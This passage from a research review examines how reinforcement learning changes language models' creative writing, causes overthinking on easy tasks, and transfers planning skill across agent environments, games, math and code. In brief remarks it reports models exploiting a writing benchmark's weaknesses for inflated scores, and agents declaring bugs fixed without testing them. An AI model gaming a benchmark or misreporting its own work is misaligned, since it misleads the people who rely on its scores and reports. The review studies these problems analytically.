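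Their own method trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell human stories from generated ones. The discriminator reads summaries of each story's plot, style and tone, and the method multiplies the story's reward by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. If too many generated stories are ominous, the discriminator learns to recognize them by their tone, and their reward falls. With this method, the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.5 preferred the model's story to a human one rose from 2% to 22%. Ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better on that measure, but its stories were much less varied.

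### Rewarding the writing

If the writing gap exists mainly because math and code rewards ignore prose, a reward for good writing should help close it. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B-Base with a reward model that compares pieces of writing, and the trained model's score on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, rose from 6.89 to 8.29. The paper warns that a model can get an abnormally high WritingBench score by exploiting the benchmark's weaknesses.

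Another approach rewards a model for meeting a rubric written for each prompt. A grading model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *RISE-RL* that this works better on some kinds of writing than others. They also tested an extension, RISE-RL, which briefly shows the model up to five important criteria that its responses keep missing. It keeps the responses written with these hints that score above the average of those written without them, and trains the model to write that way without the hints.

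They started from two finished Qwen3 models with thinking turned off:

| Training | WritingBench, 4B | CreativeWriting-V3, 4B | WritingBench, 14B | CreativeWriting-V3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| SFT | 66.4 | 33.0 | 73.3 | 60.6 |
| Plain rubric reward | 70.9 | 43.3 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| RISE-RL | 72.2 | 46.7 | 77.4 | 71.0 |

The plain rubric reward raised the larger model's WritingBench score by almost 14 points but left its creative writing score unchanged. RISE-RL raised both scores. This suggests that a missing reward explains part of the gap, but a general writing reward may not be enough to improve fiction. The experiment doesn't test whether a writing reward can undo damage from math training, because Hou and colleagues did not first measure any such damage.

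The smaller model's gain in creative writing is also less certain than it looks in the table. When the team continued training with the plain rubric reward, the score rose to 44.6 and then fell to 42.5, so the choice of checkpoint can change the score by about 2 points. RISE-RL scored only 2.2 points higher than the best of these scores.

In the smaller model, the plain rubric reward raised the total score but lowered coherence and style. RISE-RL improved every quality the team measured, but the larger model trained with it still made mistakes. When asked for a scene from a gladiator's day with no combat, it included a fight and added a summary after the story.

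Hou and colleagues also report that RISE-RL increased the variety of the smaller model's stories by 5.8%. A judge model compared sets of six stories from different versions of the model and rated the difference in variety from −3 to +3, where 1 meant "slightly more diverse". The team converted these ratings to a score between 0 and 1, and the 5.8% is the relative rise in that score. If the original model scored about 0.5, the rise equals less than a fifth of a point on the judge's scale.

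## Checking for overthinking on easy tasks

Reinforcement learning on math can teach a model to reason at length, and the model may then do so even on questions it could answer immediately. Researchers call this overthinking. The model may write far more than it needs to and give the same answer, or it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The evidence that reasoning models write too much on easy questions is strong, but the evidence that overthinking makes them get easy questions wrong is much weaker.

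### Text after the first correct answer

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of overthinking. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, reasoning models similar to OpenAI's o1 used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models, or about 20 times as many. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, worked out the answer 13 times in 901 tokens.

Two metrics measure waste. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens that the model writes up to its first correct answer, and it is zero if the response never contains the correct answer. QwQ first reached the correct answer, 5, after 39 of its 901 tokens, so its outcome efficiency was 4.3%. Process efficiency is the share of the response's tokens that belong to solutions that try a new approach, whether or not they are correct. GPT-4o sorted QwQ's 13 solutions into seven approaches. The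 first solutions to use each approach totaled 323 tokens, so QwQ's process efficiency was 35.8%.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary school) | Llama-3.3-70B | 95.6 | 166 | 95.6% | 100% |
| | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| MATH500 (competitions) | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.4 | 553 | 75.4% | 100% |
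| | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

The reasoning models wrote four to five times as much as Llama on both tests. Their accuracy was 18 to 21 points higher on MATH500 but only about 1.5 points higher on ASDIV.

Outcome efficiency exaggerates the waste because it counts every check as useless, although some checks catch errors and a first answer can't be identified as right in advance. The measure also partly reflects accuracy, so Llama scores 75.4% on MATH500 even though it gives one solution and stops. Because these models come from different developers, the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra text is due to reinforcement learning.

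### Easy questions with thinking on and off

In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, keeping the parameters the same. They report that on simple reasoning, such as school math and date arithmetic, thinking mainly helped models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters. On recall questions, it gave almost no benefit.

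Their detailed results for the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, are less clear-cut:

| Test | Accuracy, off → on | Words written, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| ASDIV, grade 1 | 97.4 → 100.0 | 47 → 320 |
| ASDIV, grade 5 | 76.0 → 90.4 | 127 → 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8 → 91.5 | 118 → 1,022 |
| Dates, easiest level | 95.9 → 99.4 | 71 → 261 |
| Dates, hardest level | 8.7 → 45.4 | 324 → 3,336 |

Thinking helped Qwen3, a large model, on fairly easy math, raising its GSM8K score by 17 points. But its score without thinking looks too low, because Llama-3.3-70B, a smaller model that doesn't reason at length, scored 92.6 on GSM8K in Chen and colleagues' tests. If the scoring program missed some of Qwen3's short answers, the true gain is smaller.

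Thinking raised accuracy on the hardest date questions by 37 points, more than at any easier level. Zhang and colleagues still call the extra thinking on these questions overthinking, because accuracy stayed below 50%.

Trivia recall clearly improved with thinking in Ma and Hewitt's tests, which qualifies the Qwen3 study's recall result. Two of that study's three recall tests give the model a text to read, so they are weak evidence about recalling facts from memory.

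### When longer reasoning gives a worse answer

Comparing accuracy with answer length across a whole test is misleading. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and 2,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 40% right. Long answers would look worse even if every token had helped. An evaluator should hold difficulty fixed, ideally by sampling many answers to the same question.

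Studies that do this often find that accuracy rises with length and then falls. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten answers to each question by length. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the second-shortest answers were the most accurate on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found a similar rise and fall for R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest chains of thought were up to 34.5 points more accurate than the longest.

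Even among answers to the same question, the wrong ones may be longer because the model kept checking and retrying after making a mistake. Stopping sooner wouldn't necessarily have helped.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested this more directly. They cut each chain of thought after every step, forced the model to answer, and recorded whether it had been right at some point but wrong at the end. These are Qwen3's results:

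| Test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first correct answer | Right earlier, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |

The results in the third column can't be achieved in practice, because stopping at the first correct answer requires the answer key. Stopping there also gives the model credit for lucky guesses. On a four-option test like GPQA, a model that guessed independently at five points would hit the right option at least once 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Guessing can't explain everything, since the team found more of these reversals on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. The AIME percentages don't match whole numbers of problems out of the contest's 30, so it is unclear how many problems or runs they are based on.

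However, the gap was largest on hard tests. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer, and its researchers had to design special tasks to make accuracy fall. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more effort neither helped nor hurt on simpler tests of what other people believe or intend. Overthinking on easy tasks therefore usually produces unnecessary text rather than wrong answers.

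### Overthinking in agents

Agents, which act in steps and see the result of each one, can overthink in a different sense. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) define it as relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. An agent might plan many steps without running anything, or declare a bug fixed without testing the code. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate about 4,000 attempts at real software issues from 0 to 10 for this behavior, without showing it whether each attempt had succeeded.

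Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. That is a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper says reasoning models scored nearly three times as high. Models with higher scores solved fewer issues. Among reasoning models, the share of issues solved was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point.

This correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. Smaller models had higher overthinking scores, but they are also generally worse at programming. An agent may also plan more because its earlier attempts failed. When o1 used its native format for tool calls, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1, so a poorly suited interface could have caused both the failures and the overthinking.

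The overthinking score also doesn't measure length. At low reasoning effort, o1 scored slightly higher than at high effort (2.8 against 2.4) and solved fewer issues (21.0% against 29.1%).

The study's best evidence comes from comparing attempts by the same model. When the researchers ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3% of issues instead of 21.0%. The score therefore helps identify bad attempts, though it may detect signs of failure rather than the cause.

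Newer models also differ in how thinking affects their use of tools. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 24% of one set of data-analysis tasks without using a tool when reasoning was off, but only 3% at high effort. GPT-5.5 answered 78% of them without a tool even at high effort.

### Proposed causes

The simplest explanation for wasted text is that the reward doesn't depend on length. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether it takes 39 tokens or 901. If another 500 tokens of checking raise the chance of being right from 97% to 98%, the expected reward rises by 0.01, with no penalty for the extra tokens.

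The choice of training problems may add to overthinking. Many developers train only on problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) points out that the problems kept need longer chains of thought, so the model gets little practice at finishing quickly. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on a single hard problem made responses longer and strengthened internal features associated with filler more than those associated with computation. Training on an easy problem instead strengthened features associated with quick arithmetic.

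Neither cause makes growth inevitable. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning shortened responses on code, logic and tabular tasks.

Two further explanations concern worse answers. One is that errors accumulate from step to step. Suppose a model needs every step to be right, and smaller steps are safer:

| Steps | Chance that each step is right | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
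| 5 | 80% | 33% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 50% |

In this invented example, splitting the problem into more steps helps at first. Beyond some point, further splitting hardly makes each step more reliable, and each added step is another chance of error, so accuracy follows an inverted U. The example assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, but reasoning models often do.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the chance of an error at each step rises as the chain grows, because the model's attention spreads over more text and it loses track of the current state. They model this chance for GPT-4o as 0.02 + 0.001d at step d, which implies that the chance of a chain with no errors falls to 50% after about 22 steps.

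The evidence that attention is the cause is incomplete. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the theory requires, and the team did not measure the other proposed component. The experiments also used only puzzles with long sequences of exact moves. The team excludes short arithmetic word problems, where it expects longer reasoning to help, so the theory can't explain why a model gives 13 solutions to 2 plus 3.

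### Training models to write less

Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview to prefer shortened versions of its own responses, which kept the first correct solution and one check, over its longest responses:

| Test | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 96.9 → 96.8 | 742 → 382 |
| GSM8K | 94.8 → 96.0 | 773 → 417 |
| MATH500 | 93.0 → 92.8 | 2,408 → 1,331 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 → 43.3 | 9,481 → 5,155 |

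The model wrote about half as much on the two easy tests with no clear loss of accuracy. The drop on AIME is one problem, so it doesn't establish that accuracy falls on hard tasks. Keeping only the first correct solution, without the check, lowered MATH500 accuracy to 91.0.

Developers can also add a length penalty during reinforcement learning. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1, and each token subtracts 0.0001. The 500 tokens of checking above would then add 0.01 to the expected reward but incur a penalty of 0.05, so the model should skip them. On a hard problem, 3,000 tokens that raise the chance of success from 20% to 60% would still be worthwhile, since they add 0.4 and the penalty is 0.3. But if they raised the chance only to 40%, the penalty would discourage reasoning that helps.

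GRPO can make this side effect worse. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns even a tiny penalty into a full-sized update that reinforces the shortest wrong answer. A developer can avoid this by giving the length bonus only to correct answers. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, S-GRPO, which gives a larger reward for a correct answer the earlier the model stops.

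A fixed limit on length can also be too strict, as the 1,000-token limit was for math in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

Using an external rule to stop the model's reasoning early also saves text, but it lowers accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues ended the reasoning once a model had given the same answer at several consecutive steps. With the strictest rule, the average chain of thought fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1 and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. The share of questions that the model had right and then got wrong rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, so shortening the reasoning did not prevent this more serious harm.

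### Effort settings in 2026 models

Many current models let the user choose how much they reason. Kimi K3's developer trains this by penalizing responses that exceed a token budget for each problem, while Inkling's varies the penalty per token according to the effort setting. Higher effort can be well worth the extra tokens on hard tasks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek figures in which raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens.

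Models also waste effort on easier tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the GPT-5.6 family and Claude Sonnet 5. It looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not improve the result. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. More typically, GPT-5.6-sol cost 2.5 times as much on command-line tasks at "extra high" effort as at "low", and Claude Sonnet 5 cost 3.0 times as much.

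The tests showed no clear sign that higher effort made answers worse. When GPT-5.6-sol went from "high" to "extra high" effort, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. But the team ran each task only once per level, and in a separate test with repeated runs, such reversals occurred at about the rate expected by chance.

Switching reasoning off doesn't always save money. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per agent task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much because it had to reread a growing history on each call. Some models don't let users turn reasoning off, including Claude Opus 5.5, which decides how much to think.

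The strongest models do adjust their reasoning to the task. *TuringSpace* (2026), a test built from interactive visual puzzles, compared thinking on the hardest quarter of tasks with thinking on the easiest quarter:

| Model | Thinking on hardest tasks relative to easiest |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0 times |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.9 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.8 times |
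| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max | at most 1.07 times |

The paper concludes that stronger models succeed by putting their thinking where it is needed rather than by thinking more. Its results suggest that the amount of thinking matters too, since raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's effort from lowest to highest increased its success rate from 29.6% to 74.4%. The ratios don't show whether the strongest models still write more than they need on the easiest puzzles.

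Choosing the right effort level in advance remains difficult. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own level from the task description, the results were not consistently better than random choice. It worked better to start at the lowest level and retry at the highest only if the answer failed a check. With this method, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on command-line tasks was 88.6%, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest level, and the cost was 17% lower. Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt, which the fixed setting didn't get, and the method needs a reliable way to check the answer.

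## Checking whether planning carries over

A model can answer questions about plans without being able to carry one out. It needs to make only one correct judgment to say whether a robot with full hands can open a drawer, but to control the robot and put away the dishes, it must choose dozens of actions in turn, see what each one did and adjust. A test of planning therefore has to let the model act and then continue from the result.

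Errors also accumulate in such a test, as they can in a long chain of thought. A model that judges 95% of single steps correctly would finish a 30-step task 21% of the time if it could not recover from a mistake.

### Questions about plans

ACPBench asks questions about planning problems, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation. It is one of the tests in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, where training on math alone seemed to help enormously:

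| Qwen3-14B-Base | ACPBench | Math average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 27.7 |
| After RL | 65.4 | 53.8 |
| After SFT (think) | 68.6 | 49.8 |
| After SFT (no-think) | 69.3 | 32.2 |

Much of this gain probably doesn't come from better planning. ACPBench's standard questions are yes/no or multiple choice with four options, so guessing in the required format would score between 25% and 50%. The base model scored only 10.7%, so unreadable answers are as likely a cause of the low score here as they were on HaluEval.

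The no-think model also gained the most on ACPBench while barely improving at math. If math skill carried over to planning, the models that improved the most at math should have gained the most on ACPBench.

In the extreme case, the training would have changed only the form of the answers. If the base model gave a readable answer to one question in six, and 65% of those answers were right, it would score about 11%. With the same accuracy, a model that answered every question readably would score 65%. The change in form probably explains some of the gain, but not all of it.

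ACPBench also strongly affects the paper's wider conclusions. Without it, the RL model gains an average of 9.5 points on the three remaining "other reasoning" tests, and the two SFT models' averages change by less than a point.

### Training in one environment and acting in another

Liu and colleagues tested planning through action. They used four simulated environments that describe the situation in text and accept an action in reply:

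- ALFWorld, which sets household tasks across several rooms;
- WebShop, an online shop where the agent has to find a product that matches a request;
- Sokoban, a grid puzzle where the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck;
- SciWorld, a laboratory where the agent carries out experiments.

None of these is math or code, so the results concern narrow reinforcement learning in general.

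The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one environment at a time. They ran each experiment with three seeds and averaged the last four checkpoints. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. The team therefore prepared two better starting models. They trained the first with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. They gave the second supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on self-generated attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

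These are the success rates, with the training environment in bold:

| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | not tested |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | not tested |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | not tested |
| Second | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
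| | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Training the first model on household tasks raised its success on them by 47 points but cut its success at shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. Training the second model in any one environment lowered its success in all the others.

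The size of the shopping loss is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the same run. The main results list 15.2, but the comparison of the two starting models lists 10.8. For the second model, the corresponding figures are 30.5 and 17.8, so its loss was either 8 or 20 points.

The first model had also learned to shop just beforehand, in 20 training steps. It may have lost this new skill more easily than an older one.

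A model's success rate may fall because it writes actions in the wrong format, even if its planning is no worse. ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, takes commands such as "open fridge", while WebShop, which simulates an online store, has the model search and filter products. After household training, a model might choose a sensible next step in the shop but write it in a form that the program rejects. Counting rejected actions separately would help distinguish formatting errors from poor planning.

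### Longer plans and richer states

Liu and colleagues looked for features of a training environment that predict how well a model keeps its other abilities. They propose two. One is the amount of information in each state, measured by the average number of characters in its description. The other is planning complexity, measured by the average length of an attempt. Here are both measures next to the second model's average loss in the three environments it did not train in, calculated from the success rates above:

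| Trained in | Average loss elsewhere (points) | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two environments with the smallest losses have fairly rich states and long attempts. Making the training environment more realistic didn't help. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld far more than Sokoban does, but training in ALFWorld cut success in SciWorld to 10.0%, compared with 13.0% after training in Sokoban.

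The measure of planning complexity counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum, and the model failed at about 86% of Sokoban puzzles. Those failures contribute about 43 of the 44 steps in Sokoban's score. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often the model fails, so an environment that needs only short plans would also look complex if its descriptions confused the model.

Four environments are also too few to identify a cause, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive. They tested one competing explanation, that models trained in Sokoban lost less elsewhere because they had learned less. When they doubled the Sokoban training, the second model's gain on the puzzles rose from 36 to 68 points, more than the 61-point gain from ALFWorld training. Its average loss elsewhere grew only from 3.7 to 4.7 points.

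*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers some further support from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. Training on a version with a larger world transferred best to other versions. It improved performance by 48% on a version with the same world and four times as many objects, matching the gain from training directly on that version. All of this transfer was between variants of one game that use the same commands.

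### Distractions, thinking and warm-up

To test whether richer states cause better transfer, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the states in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, a detail might be that the wall is blue. They kept the goal, the available actions and the reward the same.

Adding the details raised success in 11 of 15 comparisons outside the training environment, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. The first model, trained in ALFWorld, scored 15.2 in WebShop without the added details and 23.8 with them, still well below its original 34.4. The second model, trained in WebShop, scored 25.8 in ALFWorld, above its starting score of 21.9.

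The added text seems to reduce forgetting, though perhaps not for the reason proposed. Liu and colleagues suggest enriching an ALFWorld state by, for example, describing a monitor that displays a random WebShop page. If this were done before a WebShop test, the model would be exposed to text from the test environment. Their percentage gains for the first starting model also don't match the success rates. They report a 32.6% improvement after ALFWorld training, but it works out to about 20% from the scores.

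Turning off step-by-step thinking in both training and testing often lowered success elsewhere:

| Second model trained in | Tested in | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 30.5 | 1.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 17.0 | 4.5 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 20.0 | 9.2 |
| Sokoban | SciWorld | 13.0 | 7.8 |
| SciWorld | ALFWorld | 19.8 | 6.2 |
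| SciWorld | Sokoban | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Thinking mattered less in the training environment. The first model reached 77.0% in ALFWorld without thinking and 73.0% with it. The second solved about 75% of Sokoban puzzles without thinking and 50% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model without a chain of thought learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment.

Alternatively, the model may always have been worse at these tasks without thinking. The published comparison has only one set of starting scores, so it can't separate forgetting caused by the training from the immediate effect of removing the chain of thought. The paper also reports declines of more than 200%, which are impossible for a success rate.

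The SFT warm-up limited score losses in the environments it covered, but it left the model more prone to losses in Sokoban, which was not in the warm-up data. Sokoban training cut the first model's WebShop score by 56% and the second model's by only 11%. WebShop training left the first model's Sokoban score almost unchanged, at 12.8, while the second model's fell from 14.1 to 9.0.

The model generated the warm-up attempts from ALFWorld and WebShop itself, and the team kept the failed ones. Practice at reading those environments and writing valid actions may therefore have been enough to protect performance, even without good examples of planning.

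### Smaller losses in other environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found mostly small gains in unfamiliar environments. They trained two Qwen2.5 instruct models with GRPO in ALFWorld, WebShop and three other environments: SearchQA, where the model answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; and BabyAI, a grid world. The table gives the change in success rate, in points:

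| Trained in | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training on ALFWorld raised the 7B model's WebShop score here from 28.6 to 34.3, whereas it had hurt shopping performance in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different model families, and the Qwen models could already shop to some extent without preparatory training, so they had no newly acquired skill to lose. Neither team tested whether these differences explain the conflicting results.

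Some large changes also don't show up in the averages. BabyAI training cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3 but raised the 3B model's from 15.3 to 28.4. Xi and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer to differences in background knowledge, observations and actions. BabyAI, for instance, is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. But both models trained with that list, so it can't explain why their WebShop scores moved in opposite directions.

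Planning complexity doesn't explain these results especially well. TextCraft was the worst training environment for the 3B model and the best for the 7B model. SearchQA, where training attempts lasted at most five turns, was second best for the 7B model. If a property of the environment determined transfer, the rankings should be more similar for two sizes of the same model.

Transfer from easy to hard tasks within the same environment, where the commands and setting stayed the same, was much stronger. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its success on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. In ALFWorld, the same experiment raised it from 21.4% to 89.7%.

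### Rewarding each move

Researchers also disagree about whether training on Sokoban improves performance on WebShop, a shopping task. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Sokoban training lowered WebShop success from both starting points. *lmgame-Bench*, which introduces a set of games for testing language models, found that training on Sokoban or Tetris improved WebShop performance, according to *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026).

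Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, also report transfer from Sokoban and two other puzzle games to ALFWorld and WebShop without further training. Their reward is unusual because it scores individual moves by their effect on the goal. A conventional puzzle-solving program calculates N(s), the smallest number of moves needed to win from state s. The credit for a move from state s to state s′ is

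N(s) − N(s′).

Suppose a Sokoban board needs 12 more moves. A good move leaves 11 and earns +1. A careless push that leaves 14 earns −2. Pushing the box into a corner where it gets stuck earns −12, the full number of moves that remained, because the board can no longer be solved.

A few large negative values like the last one could dominate the training, so Wang and colleagues compress the credit with the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which turns +1 into 0.88 and −12 into −3.18. They then rescale the result and add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage, which still depends on whether the model won.

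Ordinary GRPO credits every move in a winning game equally, so rewarding each move separately teaches planning more directly and might transfer better. But the Sokoban experiments also differed in their models and training setups, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Training on math or code

No one seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train a model on ordinary math problems and compare how well it acts in WebShop or ALFWorld before and after. *MENTOR* (2025) comes close. It trains an agent on math problems using mathematical tools, then tests it on tasks that require search and other unfamiliar tools. But the agent practices multi-step tool use during training, so success would not show that the agent had learned to act from solving math problems.

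Code offers better evidence because programming can require a long sequence of actions. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks. The agent used a command line and earned partial credit for each requirement it met. In tasks that changed an existing program, it earned nothing if it broke a working feature.

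The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks. These are three of them:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing issues in software projects) | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (adding features) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| SWE-Marathon (building complete systems) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

SWE-Marathon tasks can run for up to ten hours, far longer than anything in the training. The model also used a different harness there (the software that gives it tools and passes on its actions). The number of tasks it solved rose only from one to five, which could easily be chance on its own, but the improvement across all the benchmarks combined is statistically significant. On DeepSWE, the median number of steps per attempt fell from 150 to 98.

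Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned habits for finishing work, such as tracking every requirement and checking its own results. They base this on attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved, and selecting those tasks favors signs of improvement. They also work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

All six benchmarks involve technical tasks on a computer, so this is transfer to longer and different jobs of a similar kind. The same group reports one case of transfer between less similar tasks, in which training another model on office work with many tools, and no software engineering, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. This suggests that some habits of multi-step work carry over between fields, though this was transfer to code rather than from it.

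### Training on games

Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each on 100 tasks from one domain (games, math or code), and tested them on 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems. The base model scored 56.0%, the code model 59.0%, the math model 62.3% and the game model 63.5%.

The games model's small lead depended on the limit on response length. That model was ahead when responses could run to about 32,000 tokens, but the math model was ahead at limits of about 2,000 and 8,000. The team trained only one model per domain, so another run could also change the order.

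Part of the game model's improvement came from finishing more of its answers. The share of responses that reached the length limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%. If the model got just under half of those newly finished answers right, they would account for its entire 7.4-point gain over the base model. Reasoning Gym also asks for a single answer to each problem, so this experiment tests whether acting improves reasoning. Having the math and code models play the games would be a better test of planning.

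Game training did not measurably change accuracy on competition math, which was 78.6% before and 78.4% after (95% interval for the change, −2.5 to +2.2 points). Success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, which could be due to chance.

Other studies do report gains in math. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on visual games improved performance by 12.3%, while SFT lowered it by 1.9%. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) raised average math accuracy from 44.5% to 48.2% by training on seven logic games, and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) found a larger gain in pass@32 after SFT and reinforcement learning on puzzles. *Stratagem* (2026) reports improvements in math and code from games, but its reward favors reasoning that looks transferable, so it doesn't test ordinary game training.

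One possible reason for the difference is that training had less math skill left to bring out in some models than in others. Qwen3.5-4B already solved most of the competition problems before it played any games. The experiments with science and logic problems showed that many weaker models improve at math after almost any reinforcement learning, so their gains from games are weak evidence that they learned to plan.

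### The strongest current models

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated that leading commercial models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, math contests and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons in these areas were growing at similar rates.

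Those models are now more than a year old, so the size of the gap is out of date. The similar growth rates are also hard to interpret, because progress in software might have carried over to computer use, or developers might have trained for both. Math contests and science questions don't test planning over a series of actions, even when they take a person a long time.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

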